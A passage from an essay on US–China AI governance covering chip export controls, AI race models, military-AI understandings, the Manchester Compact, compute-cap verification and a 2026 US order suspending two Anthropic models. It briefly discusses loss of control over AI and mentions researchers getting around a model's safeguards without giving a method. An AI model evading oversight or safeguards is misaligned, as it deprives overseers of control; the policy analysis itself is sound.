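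In July, American lawmakers moved to put the three chip measures in the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese state media have since covered the Dutch objections extensively. An analyst quoted in *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (Chu, 2026) urged the EU to respond more as a bloc. China gains from the quarrel whether or not the MATCH Act passes, because allies who resent one another share less information about suspicious buyers.

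If Beijing retaliates against allies that comply with Washington, Washington has to threaten them with larger penalties. In the earlier illustration, an ally would give up a sale to avoid a penalty of 3. If Beijing imposes a penalty of 2 for refusing to sell, Washington has to threaten 5, and an ally that complies loses the sale and also suffers Beijing's penalty.

China also has reasons for restraint. Its factories depend on ASML's machines and engineers, so acting directly against ASML would hurt those factories first. Each mineral embargo also encourages other countries to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Beijing's threats are therefore most useful before an ally decides whether to join US restrictions, and they become less effective each time Beijing carries them out.

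### Does compulsion solve the problem?

The Netherlands opposes the act, even though it would bind Japanese and American toolmakers as well as ASML. A government that feared only being undercut should welcome that, so the Dutch seem to have other objections, though free riding may still be part of the problem.

An ally's opposition to the act is weak evidence that it is not free riding. American firms already face strict controls, and nobody expects Washington to lift them if the allies refuse to match them. A free rider would therefore oppose the act too, since it already benefits from the others' restraint and would gain nothing by joining. To find out whether an ally is free riding, Washington would have to make its own restraint depend on the allies', which it could hardly do while believing the sales are dangerous.

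Heinen's remarks and Europe's different aims towards Chinese AI are better evidence, and suggest that at least part of the Dutch government sees less danger in DUV sales than Congress does. Japan's case may differ, because its toolmakers compete with American ones and its government sees China as more of a threat. A single law aimed at both countries applies the same approach to two different problems.

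Compulsion can work well when the problem is undercutting. In 2020, TSMC gave up Huawei, a very large customer, rather than lose access to American equipment. A common rule also assures each toolmaker that its competitors must refuse the same order.

Forcing a supplier to obey export rules does not always stop intermediaries from diverting its chips. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors, apparently ordered by another Chinese customer. TSMC was willing to obey the rule but had not known where the chip would end up. Washington has few inspectors abroad and needs other governments' customs officers, company records and intelligence to find such intermediaries. A government that thinks the rule is illegitimate can meet its legal obligations and still put less effort into finding them.

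Forced agreement may also be short-lived. If the Netherlands aligned only to escape American penalties, it would want to loosen its rules once the threat eased. The bills address this by requiring Washington to reimpose controls on an ally that backslides. But that threat depends on each administration's willingness to carry it out, and under the House version it would expire after five years. The Netherlands has kept its limit on EUV machines without such a law.

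Companies could also respond by designing out American parts, but the MATCH Act would make this harder. A company can escape a 25 percent threshold by replacing enough American components to fall below it, but to escape a threshold of zero it must replace them all. The House bill also covers foreign products containing chips that officials may presume to be made with American technology, so a toolmaker would need chips made without American software or machines at any stage.

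No toolmaker can manage that soon. ASML would have to replace its San Diego light sources and then find a source of chips that barely exists outside China. A slower shift is more likely. A European or Japanese company starting a new product has a reason to avoid American suppliers where it can, and its government has a reason to pay for alternatives. Chinese toolmakers have the strongest reason, because both bills would cut them off from allied as well as American components. If they succeed in replacing those components, they will create a supply chain that the foreign direct product rule cannot reach.

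The positive incentives that the Senate bill prefers would be an easier way to find out what the allies want. Washington could offer to share the loss from cancelled service contracts, or promise help if Beijing retaliated against Dutch industry. ASML's full order book makes this a good time to try. A government that mainly feared losses and retaliation might accept, while a refusal would show that it did not think the limit was worth having.

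## Attempts to agree limits on AI itself

A limit on AI itself would restrain every party, whereas the dispute over ASML's machines is about what China may buy. Each party would therefore give up some of its own civilian benefits. If the United States and China capped the training of AI models, hospitals, software firms and consumers in both countries would go without whatever the models prevented by the cap could have done for them.

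In return for limiting its own AI, each side would get a rival that also held back and a lower risk that its own companies would build something they couldn't control. An embargo lowers that risk only in the country it targets, if at all. Whether such an agreement is worth making depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is and how much it would lose by coming second.

### A model of the race

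*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

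A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by skipping a few precautions.

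Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, since the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, at

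s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if μ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its margin Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and winning that way is worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a margin of 0.1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), that level is only 0.1.

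This table applies the formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster: no team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so these figures are not forecasts, and the comparisons matter more. Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a larger μ. Extra teams usually raise it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about how they compare.

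The model also shows why fear of disaster may not be enough to keep teams careful. With two teams, maximum enmity and no information, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both chose full safety, each could expect 0.5, but a team that then cut its precautions by a small amount ε would gain ε from a better chance of winning and lose only ε/2 from the added risk of disaster. The teams face something very like a prisoner's dilemma, even though a disaster would ruin both and they agree on exactly how likely it is.

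In this model, civilian value affects e, which measures how bad it is to come second. Coming second is much worse if the winner would take the markets or gain a decisive military advantage than if its AI would bring cheaper goods and new medicines to everyone. Civilian benefits therefore make the race more dangerous only to the extent that the winner keeps them.

The result on information complicates treaty design, because inspectors who count chips will also learn who is ahead. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* puts the American lead in frontier models at months rather than years. The leader has the least room for caution when its lead is narrow and both sides can see it. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the model can't show what inspections would achieve by making an agreement enforceable.

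### Longer races, shared prizes and pre-emption

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single decision, while *To regulate or not* (2019) models it as many rounds in which careless developers move faster but may suffer a setback. If the race will end soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. If the end is far off, the case for regulation depends more on the details, and under some conditions society does better when developers take more risks. In the basic version of the model, a setback hurts only the careless developer, which fits a product failure better than a loss of control over AI.

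*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the original race model but lets firms promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. In the model, firms often gain by making this promise, and more often when the race is more dangerous. A similar promise between countries would lower enmity (e), because the loser would share in the winner's success. But the promise would have to be credible, and it would be hard to enforce against a state that had already won the race.

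*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. If the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone, players race however large the catastrophe is. In simple terms, a player whose rival will deploy a risky system anyway faces the catastrophe whether or not it deploys one first, so only the advantage of winning affects its decision.

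*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that this choice is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In a prisoner's dilemma each side takes the other's decision as given, but a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. The paper also argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers expect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

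These models give different results mostly because they start from different payoffs, which nobody has measured. The agreements governments have been willing to sign are some evidence of what they think the payoffs are.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China started with nuclear weapons, reaching an understanding in 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use them. The South China Morning Post expected that they might discuss this in more detail in 2026. Neither country gives up any civilian benefit by making this promise, and probably no leader wants to hand that decision to AI.

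Limits on military AI in general have been harder to agree on. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but the United States and China refused to sign, according to RealClearWire (2026). None of the signatories has computing power comparable to that of either country.

China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reports that they did not discuss it in depth and that no talks followed. They agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University.

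The September 2026 agreement, made during Xi's state visit to Washington, is in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both set up a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and said the two sides had agreed to use the term. But the Chinese text calls it AI, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

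Neither text limits what anyone may build or defines the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

The November understanding goes further but is much less solid. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows that his wording shifted from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and then to a rule against launching a major operation "without a human being involved". A rule covering only the launch of a major operation would change almost nothing, whereas one covering any decision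 would affect targeting software and air defences that react in seconds.

Voice of America reported in November that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's call for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account describes no specific mechanism. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. An inspector would have trouble checking it anyway, because an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks "approve" after two seconds are both involved in the decision.

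| Commitment | What it covers | Position of the US and China | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both accepted it | Statement of principle |
| Military declaration, February 2026 | Military uses of AI | Neither signed | Written declaration |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Talking, with no limit on AI | Both accepted them | Parallel written texts |
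| Military understanding, November 2026 | Any military decision, or only major operations | Both accepted it, according to Bessent | Spoken American account |
| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | AI systems in general | Not agreed | British proposal |

The two governments have accepted least where a limit would affect civilian AI, as the claim about civilian value predicts. But they also refused the February declaration, which concerned only military uses. A country can object to a limit on AI solely because it would lose a military advantage, without considering its software industry.

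### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that would cover civilian systems as well. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) builds on four guardrails:

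- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Three of these would take away fairly few civilian benefits. Companies could report incidents and admit outside testers while continuing to train and sell their models. The guardrail on control could take away more. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham the day before he spoke, saying that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend. If the compact required developers to prove that they met this guardrail before releasing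 a powerful model, none could do so today, and the requirement would work as a moratorium. If it required only reasonable effort, it would allow roughly what companies do now.

The proposal doesn't yet specify which of these Burnham means. It includes no threshold, inspectorate or penalty, though the institute promised to publish details of new standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. Britain is also offering other countries the institute's expertise in testing models, which would be useful to a government without such an institute but is little incentive for the United States or China.

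The prospects for international limits on AI depend largely on Trump, who told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Xi had also called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

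### Proposals for limits on computing power

Researchers have proposed limits in much more detail than governments have. Most of their proposals measure AI development by the number of calculations used to train a model, because large clusters of chips are easy to find even though their civilian and military uses look alike. The proposals differ on whether to supervise large training runs or forbid them.

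*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for supervision. Each country would regulate training above a threshold, as the European Union already does by placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. An international agency would check that the national rules met a common standard, and only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips.

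Access to chips is therefore the reward, and denial of access is the penalty. Members give up little because civilian development continues under supervision, while countries outside the agreement find it hard to build anything large. In effect the scheme uses supplier denial to obtain mutual restraint, so it also has the weaknesses of supplier denial.

China is the hardest country to attract with an offer of chips, because it is determined to stop needing foreign ones. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies for Nvidia's H200 chip, which he attributed to their efforts to develop their own. The offer would attract countries with no chip industry, but their membership matters less.

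*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to enforce limits that doesn't depend on chips. An international organisation would certify countries, and members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country. Countries with large export industries would then have a commercial reason to join, as American chemical companies had to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. But customs officers can't easily tell whether a factory used AI from an uncertified country to design a washing machine, whereas they can identify a drum of chemicals. And if nearly every supply chain uses AI, the rule amounts to a general trade embargo.

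*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) goes much further and would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

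An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, though a developer might get only 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations. A developer cheating with clusters too small to require registration would therefore have to link many of them or wait a very long time.

People could keep using existing AI, so members would keep today's civilian benefits but give up future ones. In return, each member would be assured that its rivals had stopped too. Penalties would apply to outsiders as well as members, and would escalate from measures such as trade restrictions to force. That is a serious answer to the problem of a single defector, but governments would have to risk a war over a data centre, and they would do so only if they were convinced that the danger was extreme.

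Any such cap needs a way to check what registered chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the owner later show inspectors training records that match the snapshots. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a cheat diverted 1 percent of the registered chips to a secret training run, a random check of 300 would catch at least one of them 95 percent of the time. Sampling would miss chips that nobody registered, so these schemes start with the chip factories.

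Under Daley's milder proposal, the United States and China would declare large training runs but not cap them. This would sacrifice the fewest civilian benefits, but it would also slow development the least. No written commitment between the two governments includes even a declaration requirement.

### Washington withdraws two models

The broadest limit a government has placed on advanced AI models came from an American export control and lasted less than three weeks. On 2 June 2026 an executive order had set up a voluntary framework that let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

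Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Eye on AI's *The Trump administration’s ban on Anthropic’s AI models is a licensing regime* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

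Anthropic could not check the nationality of its users on that scale, so it switched the models off for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that this order was new in law because it governed the mere use of a model, whereas export controls normally govern the transfer of technology.

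The government let Anthropic restore the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October article on what it calls a de facto licensing system. By then OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6, under government pressure, to organisations the government had vetted.

The order was supplier denial by one government, without the agreement of any rival. But it shows that a limit reaches people it wasn't meant for when the supplier can't tell its users apart. The US government wanted to keep two models from foreigners, and Americans lost access as well. A rule against military use would be even harder to apply, because a company would have to work out what each customer was doing, not just where the customer came from.

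Allied customers lost access along with Chinese ones. Eye on AI described panic in Europe over its dependence on American AI and delight among Chinese developers of open-source models, which users can run on their own computers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

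These early reactions don't show how many customers switched, and a nineteen-day interruption may not have led many to do so. But a European hospital that has lost access to its American model once has a reason to keep a Chinese one in reserve, which gives Chinese developers more foreign customers to lose if Beijing agrees to a limit.

### Does shared fear create a shared interest?

Hopes for a broad agreement rest on the idea that losing control of AI would be as bad for Beijing as for Washington. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* argues that the two countries share this risk and that talking to China about it serves American interests. If the risk is shared, AI differs from most weapons because a country that gets ahead may endanger itself as much as its rival.

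How far this changes the incentives depends on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. In a hypothetical case with two countries, each gains 3 by pressing ahead with AI, each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and each country that presses ahead adds p to the probability of catastrophe.

| Believed value of p | Expected harm to itself from its own AI | Expected harm if both press ahead | What the country wants |
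|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 8 | To hold back, whatever its rival does |
| 2% | 2 | 4 | Joint restraint, but it is tempted to cheat |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | To press ahead, even if its rival does too |

A difference of only a few percentage points in what governments believe can determine whether a treaty is needed or possible. If they put the figure at 4 percent, nobody needs a treaty; at 2 percent, a treaty with good inspections could work; and at 1 percent, a government has no interest in one. Larger civilian benefits raise these thresholds. If pressing ahead were worth 6 instead of 3, a government that put the figure at 2 percent would lose interest in joint restraint, and one that put it at 4 percent would be tempted to cheat.

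The table is based on the assumption that each developer's risk adds to the total. If one reckless developer is enough to create the full risk, Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule applies, and a country that accepts the 4 percent figure will hold back only as long as its rival does. This is the trap in the pre-emption model, but it also makes an agreement possible if inspections can assure each side that the other is holding back.

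Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes, while Xi says that it must develop under human control. In Shenzhen, Trump conceded that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. But Bessent, describing the military understanding, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This fear of a rival's AI gives the United States a reason to develop its own faster.

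Xi's statements are more encouraging, but they are weak evidence that China is afraid, since it would gain from an American slowdown either way. An offer from Beijing to let inspectors into its own data centres would be more convincing, but neither government made such an offer in its September text.

I think the disagreement about danger is the bigger obstacle for now.

This obstacle may not be permanent, since governments can change their minds about a risk much faster than they can change the value of an industry. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 changed nuclear suppliers' minds about the risk of their exports. The incident channel could matter more than its vague wording suggests. If the two governments tell each other about serious failures of control, they will at least estimate the danger from the same evidence, but they first have to agree on what counts as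 an incident.
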